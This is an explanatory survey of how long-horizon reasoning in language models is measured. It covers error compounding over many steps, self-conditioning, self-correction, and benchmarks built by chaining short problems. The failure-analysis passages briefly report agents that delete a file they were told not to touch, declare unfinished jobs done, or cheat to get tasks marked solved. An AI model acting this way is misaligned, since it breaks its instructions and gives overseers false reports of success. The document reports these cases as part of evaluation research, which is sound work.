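# Measuring Long-Horizon Reasoning and Planning in Language Models

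## What sustained reasoning is and how its length is counted

Long-horizon reasoning means solving problems that take many steps, where later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. A language model may answer a hard examination question correctly and still fail at a job that takes a person a working day. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes typical failures on long jobs: the model loses track of an earlier decision, declares a half-finished job done, or drifts away from its goal. Tests of long-horizon reasoning are meant to measure how long a task can get before such failures become common. The result depends a good deal on what "long" means, and researchers define it in several ways.

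### Tokens, chains of thought and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be single characters, parts of words or whole words. According to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token is roughly four characters or three-quarters of a word, so a 300-word page is about 400 tokens. A model's context is the text it takes in when it produces a response, and its context window is the largest context it can accept. In many models, the quality of reasoning drops too far well before the context reaches this limit. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls the point where this happens the "effective context window".

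A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. For instance, a model asked to multiply two three-digit numbers might write out the partial products and then add them. Writing these steps down helps because the model computes in separate cycles. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the written tokens as carrying the state of the work from one cycle to the next. It also warns against reading them as a faithful explanation of how the model reached its answer, because experiments have found that they are not.

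A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples of reasoning models. Their chains of thought are longer than older ones and, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025), also show deeper reasoning, wider exploration of alternatives, and reflection on earlier steps. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, says that one response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Users of OpenAI's models pay for these tokens but do not see them, and the tokens take up room in the context window. The number of tokens a model may spend on one attempt is its reasoning budget, and the recorded chain of thought from that attempt is a reasoning trace.

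An agent is a model that can take actions as well as write. Software called a scaffold, or harness, gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses what to do next. Scaffolds also handle memory and retries. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, so an agent's score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

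### Planning and execution

In an example from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), an agent booking a flight plans to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and airline reviews, then apply any discounts, then pick a flight by cost and travel time. Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order. Execution means carrying out steps that the agent, or someone else, has already decided. An agent can book the wrong ticket because of an execution error, such as misreading a baggage fee, or a planning error, such as comparing prices before applying the discounts.

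To study execution by itself, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words, then named words from it and asked for the running total. The list of words is the plan and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge, so the model only has to look up the numbers and add them.

Almost every model got the first step right. When the models received one word per turn and had to answer without a chain of thought, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the small open models in this experiment, had fewer than half of its runs fully correct within 15 turns. Reasoning models lasted far longer. In a version that listed all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exact figures for these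 2025 models are mostly of historical interest. The spread is more informative, because leading models of the same year differed by a factor of 18 in how many trivial steps they could chain.

The same paper defines three terms that make such comparisons exact. Step accuracy is the share of individual steps a model does correctly, given the state before each step. If a model's running total is already off by five and it adds the next number properly, that step counts as correct. Task accuracy is the share of whole tasks completed correctly, so the same run counts as a failure. Horizon length is the number of steps at which task accuracy falls to a stated level, usually 50%. A small gain in step accuracy can lengthen the horizon a great deal, and the next section explains the formula.

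### Four units of length

Dependent steps are the easiest unit to control. In an artificial task like the running total, the designer sets their number in advance.

For agents, researchers more often count actions in an environment, such as clicks, commands, database queries or movements of a robot arm. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counts the fewest actions that would complete the task, because the number an agent actually takes also depends on how clumsy the agent is. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes at least eight actions, from the first search through filtering by price and sorting by rating to the checkout. It is still an eight-action task if an agent needs fifty because it keeps failing at one of them. When the researchers lengthened tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics, success rates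 fell sharply at quite different lengths, and they suggest comparing action counts across domains only tentatively.

Reasoning tokens measure how much text a model generates while working on a task. They are useful for setting limits and estimating costs, but they are a poor measure of what the task requires, because a wordy model and a terse one can solve the same problem at very different lengths, and the count is known only after the attempt ends.

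The fourth unit is human working time. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do autonomously, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of estimates, explains that this is not how long an AI system can work alone, though people often read it that way. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. For example, they can often write a program in one go where a person would write, run and revise it.

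Human time is easy to understand and allows comparison between tasks that have no steps in common. But tasks that take a person an hour can vary in difficulty for a model, depending on the domain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning tasks. A later note, METR (2026), attributes this partly to poor perception. The 2025 analysis also suggests that human time may be the wrong measure for questions about videos. Models could answer more than half of the questions about hour-long videos, but a person who takes an hour to answer such a question presumably spends most of that time watching.

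A single task can be long in one unit and short in another. Keeping a running total over 2,000 words takes 2,000 steps. A person who needed five seconds for each step would finish in under three hours, and a model that wrote ten tokens per addition would use 20,000 tokens. An agent that could run code would need only one action, a short program, which would remove most of the difficulty. A hard mathematical proof, by contrast, may fill half a page and contain only a handful of steps, though the person who found it needed weeks. A model searching for the same proof may write a very long chain of thought, full of failed attempts that don't appear in the finished argument.

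The claim that a model "can handle 1,000 steps" means little unless the reader knows what counted as a step and which tools the model had.

### Long tasks, long inputs and many separate tasks

Twenty people could also split up the running total, each adding up 100 of the words, and one of them could then add the twenty subtotals. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the version with all the words in one list can in theory be done in parallel like this, so it is unclear whether that version counts as a long task.

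By METR's standard, keeping a long running total is not a long task. METR counts as a task only a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people working in parallel could finish in an hour. METR contrasts this with repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Adding people would not help much there. The running total is still a good test of whether a model can execute many steps without a slip, but it gives little evidence of whether the model can build on its own discoveries.

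Researchers differ on what counts as a longer task. Wang and colleagues lengthen tasks in two ways, one of which is to join several independent tasks into a single assignment. Their reason is that joined tasks can interfere with each other. For example, a robot arm that is stacking cubes may knock over a cylinder, so the agent has to keep checking on one goal while it works on the next. If the parts do interfere, the joined task is also at least somewhat longer in METR's sense. Otherwise it is a batch of short tasks, and a falling success rate may show only that more tasks offer more chances to fail. A reader comparing two papers that both report "longer" tasks has to check how each one lengthened them.

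Long inputs can also be mistaken for long reasoning. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes LongBench v2 as a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about material of 8,000 to 2 million words. Answering them may take a great deal of reading but few decisions. METR puts searching a ten-million-word text for a few facts in the same category as solving the thousand mathematics problems, because many readers could divide the pages among themselves.

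Chen and colleagues distinguish between long context, long horizon and long-term memory. Long context is the amount of text a model can attend to at once. Long horizon is the number of successive decisions a task requires. Long-term memory is the whole system's ability to keep information from one step or session to a later one. Any of them can occur without the others. A scaffold can take a model with a small context window through a long task by periodically summarising the work, though the summaries may omit something that matters later. A system with a very large window may start every session with no record of the last. A chatbot that stores its users' preferences has long-term memory, even if it never performs a long task.

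In practice, the properties affect one another. A long task usually produces a long input because the agent's past actions and their results accumulate in its context.

### Why a failed run is hard to interpret

An agent may work for hours on a programming task, fail the final check and score zero for any of several quite different reasons.

An agent that fails a long task may have met a step that was too hard for it, which it would have failed in a task of any length. It may also have lost its plan or one of its instructions. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that is told not to change sensitive system files but later writes and runs a script that deletes one, although the instruction is still in its context. Or the agent may have missed an error, as when a command fails silently, the agent treats it as done, and every later command depends on a change that never took place. Finally,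 the context may have filled up. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that scrolls through a long list of contributors to a software project, where the first figures it read drop out of the context window before it can compare them.

An agent may also fail for reasons that have less to do with ability, such as reaching its limit on tokens or actions. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025), which tests agents on sequences of related tasks, distinguishes between wrong answers, runs in which the agent carries out several operations but never submits a result, runs that break the required format, and runs that overflow the context window. A larger limit might prevent some of these failures but would not help with others.

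The test itself may also be faulty. METR checks whether models had enough tokens and looks for false successes from cheating, where an agent gets a task marked as solved by a forbidden or unintended route. It also repairs broken tasks, which produce false failures. If 2% of the tasks in a test are impossible, no model can score above 98%, and METR points out that the estimated task length at which models succeed 99% of the time would then be zero for every model.

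Working out the cause of a failure afterwards is possible but laborious, and the results depend on the categories. Wang and colleagues used seven categories and allowed a run to fall under several, since a forgotten instruction can lead to a bad plan and the bad plan to a chain of errors. Two experts who independently labelled the same 40 failed runs reached decent but far from unanimous agreement, with a kappa of 0.61 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A language model labelled the larger set of runs, and from those labels the researchers concluded that planning errors and memory problems dominate as tasks lengthen.

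*OdysseyArena* (2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Its researchers reviewed 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro by hand and found that inability to plan contributed to only 2. Poor exploration, where the agent settles on a mediocre strategy without testing alternatives, appeared in 38, and trouble using information from earlier in the run appeared in 27. The two studies used different tasks and models, which may explain much of the difference. Some of it probably comes from labeling, since another researcher could well call settling too early on a mediocre strategy a planning error.

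Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have repeatedly mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. They note that in one much-discussed set of puzzle experiments, models followed the correct plan for many steps before going wrong, which suggests that they had the right plan but made errors in carrying it out. A final pass or fail result cannot distinguish these two kinds of failure, and it becomes less informative as tasks grow longer, because a run can go wrong in more places. To find the cause, an evaluator has to change one condition at a time, for example by supplying the plan or raising the token limit, and see whether the failure goes away.

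## Calculating how errors build up over many steps

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a ten-step task about nine times in ten, a 69-step task half the time, and a 500-step task less than once in a hundred attempts. Pessimists use this arithmetic to argue that language models must eventually fail at long tasks, while optimists use it to argue that small improvements in per-step accuracy make much longer tasks feasible. The arithmetic holds only under three assumptions, and measurements of real models contradict each of them to some degree.

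### The formula and its assumptions

Write p for step accuracy, as a probability. A two-step task succeeds when both steps do, which happens with probability p × p, and by the same reasoning a task of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. To find the horizon length H, set this equal to the success rate of interest, s, and solve:

p^H = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is −0.6931 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps. Raising p to 0.999 gives about 693 steps.

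| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The required success rate, s, matters as much as the choice of model. A model with 99.9% step accuracy can complete about 693 steps at a 50% success rate, but only about ten at 99%.

Sinha and colleagues derive the formula in this form from three assumptions. Step accuracy is constant, so the model is as likely to get step 400 right as step 4. Steps are independent, so an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. The model never corrects itself, so any single error fails the whole task. They offer the derivation as an illustration and then show that the models they tested violate its assumptions.

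The argument is older than reasoning models. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong et al., 2025) traces it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who applied it in 2023 to tokens instead of steps. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has only a 37% chance of being entirely right. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time were doomed to fail on long outputs.

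### Why a small gain on a short test can matter

When p is close to 1, the formula for the horizon at 50% success simplifies to H ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 98% to 99% increases the horizon from 34 steps to 69, while raising it from 50% to 51% leaves the horizon at about one step.

This is why Sinha and colleagues call diminishing returns an illusion. Suppose a model starts with 99% step accuracy and its horizon doubles three times. Its step accuracy rises to 99.5%, then 99.75%, then 99.875%. Progress on short tests appears to have nearly stopped, because scores have risen by less than one percentage point in total, but the horizon has grown from 69 steps to about 554. Exponential growth in task length, which METR has reported for software tasks, is therefore compatible with a flattening curve on short tests.

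The same property makes horizons hard to predict from short tests. An evaluator who checks 1,000 separate steps and finds one error would estimate p at 99.9% and the horizon at 693 steps. But with only one error observed, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, which puts the horizon anywhere between roughly 125 and 27,000 steps, even if all three assumptions hold. An evaluator therefore more or less has to run a model for thousands of steps to learn how it performs at that length.

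### The running-total experiments

Sinha and colleagues designed the running-total task to do this. They first tested the effect of size, using open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Nearly all of them would have scored about the same on a one-step test, but with one word per turn and no chain of thought, the larger models kept the total correct for much longer.

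It isn't obvious why larger models should do better on a task that needs so little knowledge. The researchers suggest that larger models contain redundant internal circuits whose errors average out. They tried to imitate this by sampling many answers from Gemma3 12B at each turn and taking the majority, but this helped only marginally. They also tested each part of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers, even over long series of questions. Accuracy fell when models had to keep a running total, and fell faster when they also had to look up values.

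Letting models reason changed the results far more than model size did. Without a chain of thought, even the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably handle more than six words in a single turn. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, handled over 100, and Grok 4 handled 384.

Applying the formula to the single-turn lengths given earlier, which are for 80% success, gives about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5, one in 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a test of single steps, all three would have scored between 99.8% and 99.99%, and the differences would have seemed too small to report.

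A model could in theory add a list in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues also built a second version in which models multiply a chain of 2 × 2 matrices, which computer scientists believe is harder to shortcut. The results were similar. No model could multiply even two matrices without a chain of thought, and reasoning substantially increased the number of matrices models could multiply.

Newer results on the running-total task are scarce. *AI Hedonic Treadmill* (2025), a post on a personal blog, describes a rerun with 500 steps spread over many turns, reasoning switched on and 100 attempts per model. GLM-4 32B got 93% of its attempts fully right, Grok-4-fast 75% and GPT-OSS 120B 49%. The author chose the models largely because they were cheap. Nobody appears to have published results on this task for the frontier models of 2026, so GPT-5's 2,176 steps are weak evidence of the current limit.

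### Whether errors lead to more errors

In the turn-by-turn experiments, step accuracy fell as the run went on, contrary to the assumption that it stays constant. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. The growing context might degrade performance whatever it contains, or the model's own earlier mistakes might make later ones more likely.

To tell these apart, they rewrote the record of the model's previous answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. A model becomes more likely to err when its context contains its own errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and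 a record full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their record of earlier turns contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell when it did.

The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes the chain of thought from earlier turns. Two further results fit the second reason, though they don't rule out the first. Non-reasoning models improved when they saw only the most recent turns, and Gemma3 models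 that wrote a chain of thought but kept the old ones in context continued to self-condition.

Asking models to check their earlier work was less useful. It helped Gemma3 at first, but it used up the context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking.

Reasoning models may still be vulnerable to mistakes in their context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that such mistakes cut the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. In that study, the mistakes may come from the user as well as from the model. The problems are also far less mechanical than adding numbers, so an earlier error can look like a reasonable idea to build on.

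The pattern is even stronger in real agent runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 of them in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. For agents working in a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Steps in these runs are therefore not independent. Unlike the doctored records, though, these figures don't establish that errors cause later errors. Harder tasks produce more errors, and an agent with one false belief may act on it for several steps in a row.

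Self-conditioning also does not shorten the horizon when any error fails the task, because errors after the first cannot change the result. Task accuracy then depends only on the model's step accuracy up to its first error. Self-conditioning does lower step accuracy averaged over whole runs, so an evaluator who puts that average into the formula will predict too short a horizon.

The software engineering figures illustrate how large this distortion can be. If errors followed the 3.0% and 40.4% rates exactly, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong over many steps. The software engineering runs averaged 28 steps. With a 4.8% error rate, 25% of 28-step runs would be free of errors, but the correct calculation uses the 3.0% rate and gives 43%.

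The same caution applies to evidence that agents get worse during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that mean step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising error rate. But by the last third, many runs have already gone wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that new mistakes, as opposed to consequences of earlier ones, fell from 58% of all mistakes in the first third to 39% in the last. A fair test of whether step accuracy stays constant would include only runs that have gone well so far. Sinha and colleagues' tests with clean records come close to this, and on their simple task the largest models' accuracy stayed nearly constant for 100 turns.

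### Fitting the formula to measured results

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula directly by varying the number of steps from 5 to 50 within each of three tasks. In the spatial task, the model tracks a 3 × 3 grid as its contents rotate and shift. In the symbolic task, it tracks seven variables holding different digits. In the social task, it follows alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new link can imply others, and then answers a question about one pair. Five models attempted each task 40 times at each of ten lengths, for a total of 6,000 trials. For each model and task, the researchers found the single value of p that made p^t fit the results best.

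Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a fitted step accuracy of 0.987 on the symbolic task, 0.929 on the spatial task and 0.863 on the social task. The formula turns these into horizons of about 53, 9 and 4.7 steps. Step accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the task, and a horizon measured on one kind of task is a poor guide to the horizon on another. All five models were old by mid-2026 and none was a reasoning model, so the absolute numbers are of limited use.

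The figure of 4.7 steps is calculated correctly, since ln(0.5) / ln(0.863) = 4.70, but the formula may not fit the measured results. Chapra and colleagues publish the success rate at every length, so readers can compare the formula's predictions with those rates.

| Model and task | | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, symbolic | predicted | 94% | 88% | 77% | 52% |
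| | observed | 97.5% | 90% | 67.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek, symbolic | predicted | 79% | 63% | 40% | 10% |
| | observed | 37.5% | 30% | 52.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, social | predicted | 48% | 23% | 5% | 0.1% |
| | observed | 35% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

With 40 trials per length, each observed figure is uncertain by up to about 16 percentage points. Claude's results on the symbolic task fit the formula well, but DeepSeek's do not. DeepSeek did no better at 5 steps than at 30, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the formula fits "without exception".

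On the social task, accuracy was already down to 35% at five steps, the shortest length tested. The researchers therefore never observed it crossing 50%, and the 4.7-step horizon is an extrapolation. The fit is also sensitive to a few successes on very long tasks. Two correct answers out of 40 at 50 steps would be very unlikely for a model with low step accuracy, so they raise the estimate of p. Many such successes were probably luck, because more than half of Claude's correct answers on this task followed wrong intermediate reasoning. The five-step result alone would give p = 0.81 and a horizon of 3.3 steps. The evidence supports about as much as saying that the horizon is fewer than five steps.

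### When some tasks or steps are harder than others

A model that handles some tasks well at any length and others badly from the start can have a success rate that barely falls with length, like DeepSeek's over the first 30 or so steps. A simple example shows how inaccurate this can make the formula.

Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy for a model, with p = 1, and the other half are harder, with p = 0.8. Average step accuracy is 0.9, so the formula predicts that the model will complete 0.9^10, or 35%, of ten-step tasks. It actually completes all of the easy ones and 0.8^10, or 11%, of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 55%. At 30 steps, the formula predicts 4%, but the true rate is still just over 50%. The formula gives a 50% horizon of about seven steps, but this model's success rate never falls to 50%, however long the tasks become.

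The formula is too pessimistic when tasks differ in difficulty, because errors cluster in the hard tasks and the easy ones have none. A single average over easy and hard problems may therefore poorly predict results on long tests built by chaining short problems.

Differences between the steps of one task have the opposite effect. If every ten-step task contains five steps at p = 1 and five at p = 0.8, the average is again 0.9, but the success rate is 0.8^5, or 33%, slightly below the 35% the formula predicts. The gap can be much larger when a few steps are very hard. A model that performs 254 steps perfectly and always fails one has an average step accuracy of 99.6%. The formula predicts a 37% chance of completing all 255 steps, but the actual chance is zero.

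In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution strategy for two puzzles and recorded which steps they got wrong. In Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step for up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces change places by sliding and jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few hard steps. Different models had trouble with different steps, so the difficulty depended partly on the model.

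Arbuzov and colleagues argue against LeCun's pessimism on the grounds that some tokens are harder to get right than others. They cite evidence that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If errors concentrate on these key tokens, and their number grows more slowly than the text, then accuracy declines much more slowly than p^t and stops declining once the key decisions are over. This is a reasonable explanation of why models can write many coherent pages, but it remains a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured both the number of key tokens and their error rates on the same test. It also gives little reason for optimism about tasks like the running total, in which every step is a key step.

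For a given average step accuracy, bunched errors make success rates fall more slowly than the formula predicts, as the mixed test shows. Chapra and colleagues argue the opposite, that success rates must fall faster because one error leads to others. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 agent runs, makes a similar argument about Qwen3 30B. The model completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts that it would complete 0.758^4, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The study attributes the gap to errors that persist from step to step. It is at least as likely that the longer tasks contained harder steps, or that small early mistakes did no harm until later.

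Qwen3 30B was not typical either. Averaged over the ten models in that study, success was 76.3% on short tasks, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. Geometric decay would reduce 76.3% to 34% on tasks four times as long. Averaging strong and weak models together explains some of the difference, for the same reason that mixing easy and hard tasks would, but under geometric decay the success rate would have kept falling between long and very long tasks.

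### What self-correction changes

The assumption that any error is fatal fits the running-total task, where one wrong addition makes every later answer wrong unless the model goes back and corrects it. It fits most agent work less well, because an agent can usually fix a mistyped command.

The formula can also account for recovery. If the model repairs a share c of its errors, only a fraction (1 − p)(1 − c) of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and for small error rates the horizon grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − c). A model with 99% step accuracy that repairs half its errors has a horizon of 138 steps instead of 69. If it repairs nine in ten, its horizon is 693 steps, the same as that of a model with 99.9% step accuracy that repairs none.

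Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents recover from their own errors when browsing the web or using desktop applications. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help. Recovery typically took two or three steps, and the slowest took 78. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. By the formula, that difference would make the horizon about 1.6 times as long, even if the newer model made errors just as often.

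Repairing errors is less closely tied to finishing the task than the formula implies. Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Repairing only some errors was apparently no better than repairing none, presumably because one unrepaired error can be enough to make a task fail. The errors in the runs that succeeded without any recovery must not have mattered to the outcome.

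How often agents recover from mistakes depends heavily on whether they get feedback showing that they are wrong. Rahman and colleagues counted a run as recovered if it solved the task despite a mistake. Agents recovered in 30.5% of runs overall, but in 72% of software engineering runs and only 19% of computer-use runs. The software agents' own reasoning missed the mistake 76% of the time, but failing tests and error messages helped them correct it. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong but seldom managed to fix it.

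Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failures, so it leaves out cases where agents acted in time to prevent one.

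Developers can also build the correction into the scaffold. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Under the plain formula, a system would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of doing this. The system handles each move separately and samples answers until one leads by three votes. If a model errs 1% of the time and its errors are independent, a wrong answer wins the vote only about once in 970,000 moves, which raises the horizon from 69 steps to roughly 670,000.

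Voting works only if the errors are random. On the hard steps of Checkers Jumping, where a model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. The puzzle takes 195 moves with 13 pieces on each side, and o4-mini never solved it at that size by voting on each move separately. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model look eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, so that it could spot bad moves by their consequences, and it solved 76% of the puzzles.

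## Building long problems by linking short ones

Long problems take a lot of work to write and check, but short ones with known answers are plentiful. An evaluator can build a long problem from short ones by using the answer to each as a number in the next, so that a solver has to work through them in order. *Scheherazade* (2024), an early attempt, chained questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems on which leading models already scored highly. Accuracy fell rapidly as the chains grew, though more gradually for OpenAI's o1-preview than for the other models.

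### How to build a chain

The evaluator starts with short problems that the model usually solves when it meets them singly. Harder ones would be of little use. A model that solves 30% of single problems should complete fewer than 1% of four-problem chains even if linking does no harm at all. Next, the evaluator replaces a number in each problem after the first with an expression containing the previous answer. A program computes the true final answer, and adding or removing problems changes the length. A chain with three links might read as follows:

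1. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 of the rolls. How many rolls are left? Call this A.
2. A school buys A + 3 boxes of 8 pencils and hands out 110 pencils. How many pencils are left? Call this B.
3. A train travels at B kilometres an hour for 3 hours and then covers another 40 kilometres. How far does it go in total?

The program computes A = 6 × 12 − 50 = 22, then B = (22 + 3) × 8 − 110 = 90, and then 90 × 3 + 40 = 310. A solver who gets 21 rolls instead of 22 ends up with 82 pencils and 286 kilometres, so checking only the final answer is enough to catch the mistake. A fourth problem that uses the 310 would make the chain longer.

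The way problems are linked affects whether a model has to solve the earlier ones. *R-HORIZON* (2025), the best-known test of this kind, adds a constant to each answer so that the result is always the number in the original problem. In one of its chains, the first answer is 809, and the second problem, about a walk that originally took 4 hours, now gives the time as "[answer1] − 805". This keeps every published answer valid, but it also lets a model solve a later problem without the earlier ones if it remembers the original or can guess the missing number. The fourth problem in the same chain concerns a 13th root of unity not equal to "[answer3] − 720". That number is 1, which anyone familiar with such problems would guess, because they nearly always exclude it.

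The researchers saw models answer the last problem correctly after getting an earlier one wrong, and they suspect that the problems were in the models' training data. They therefore count a chain as correct only if every answer is correct. Remembered answers are useless when the links put new numbers into each problem, as in the bakery example.

### How far chains fall below the product

To build its mathematics chains, *R-HORIZON* keeps only problems that contain a whole number and have a whole-number answer. A language model then checks which numbers are needed to solve each problem. This leaves 257 of the 500 problems in MATH500, a set of competition-style questions, and 28 of the 30 in each of the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Chains contain up to 16 MATH500 problems or 5 AIME problems. The test also includes web-search questions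 of up to five parts, and programming problems that appear together in one prompt but are not linked.

The researchers ran 25 reasoning models, most with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and compared each model's accuracy on chains with the product of its accuracies on the single problems. The table gives some of their results. Its product column is the average single-problem accuracy raised to the power of the chain length, which is about equal to the researchers' product if chains mix problems at random.

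| Model | Problems | Single problem | Chain length | Product | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

Most of these results are far below the product, but the first is not. Qwen3 did almost equally well on single problems from the two AIME years, yet its accuracy on chains was slightly below the product for 2024 and less than half of it for 2025. Linking alone can't explain the 2025 shortfall. The 2024 problems may have been more familiar from training, or the 2025 ones may have needed longer solutions.

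Most errors were in solving individual problems, and comparatively few were in working out the links. Models also often stopped after answering only some of the problems. They tended to spend too many tokens on the early ones, and even DeepSeek-R1 did this. As chains grew longer, the typical error position settled at 4,000 to 6,000 tokens into the response for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Qwen model and 8,000 to 10,000 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The researchers interpret this as a limit on how long each model can reason effectively.

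Chains of programming tasks show a similar shortfall in newer models. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) combines existing tasks in four settings. In one, a model has to repair several bugs whose fixes touch the same files. In another, it has to complete proofs that a series of functions is correct, where each function's output feeds the next. A program assembles the tasks and keeps a combination only if every part is still unsolved in the combined code and the combined reference solution passes the final check. In the largest drop, the strongest model's success rate fell from 94% on single problems to 35% on groups of three, whereas multiplying the single-problem rates gives 83%.

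### Training on chains

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, used chains to train a model as well as to test it. They linked GSM8K problems so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings determined the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet determined the length of a letter. Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small model, solved 82.8% of single problems. The product rule predicts 68.5% for chains of two and 56.8% for chains of three, but the model solved 35.1% and 20.1%.

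Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require skills that single problems don't, such as keeping track of intermediate values. In their model, the chance of completing each link is the single-problem accuracy multiplied by a second factor for the extra demands of its position in the chain. Their results imply a second factor of about 0.51 at the second link, 0.69 at the third, 0.40 at the fourth and 0.64 at the fifth. The factor stays well below 1 but doesn't decline steadily. It also includes the effect of anything else that makes a linked problem harder than the original, including the arithmetic of the link itself ("10 × Answer #1") and less convenient numbers.

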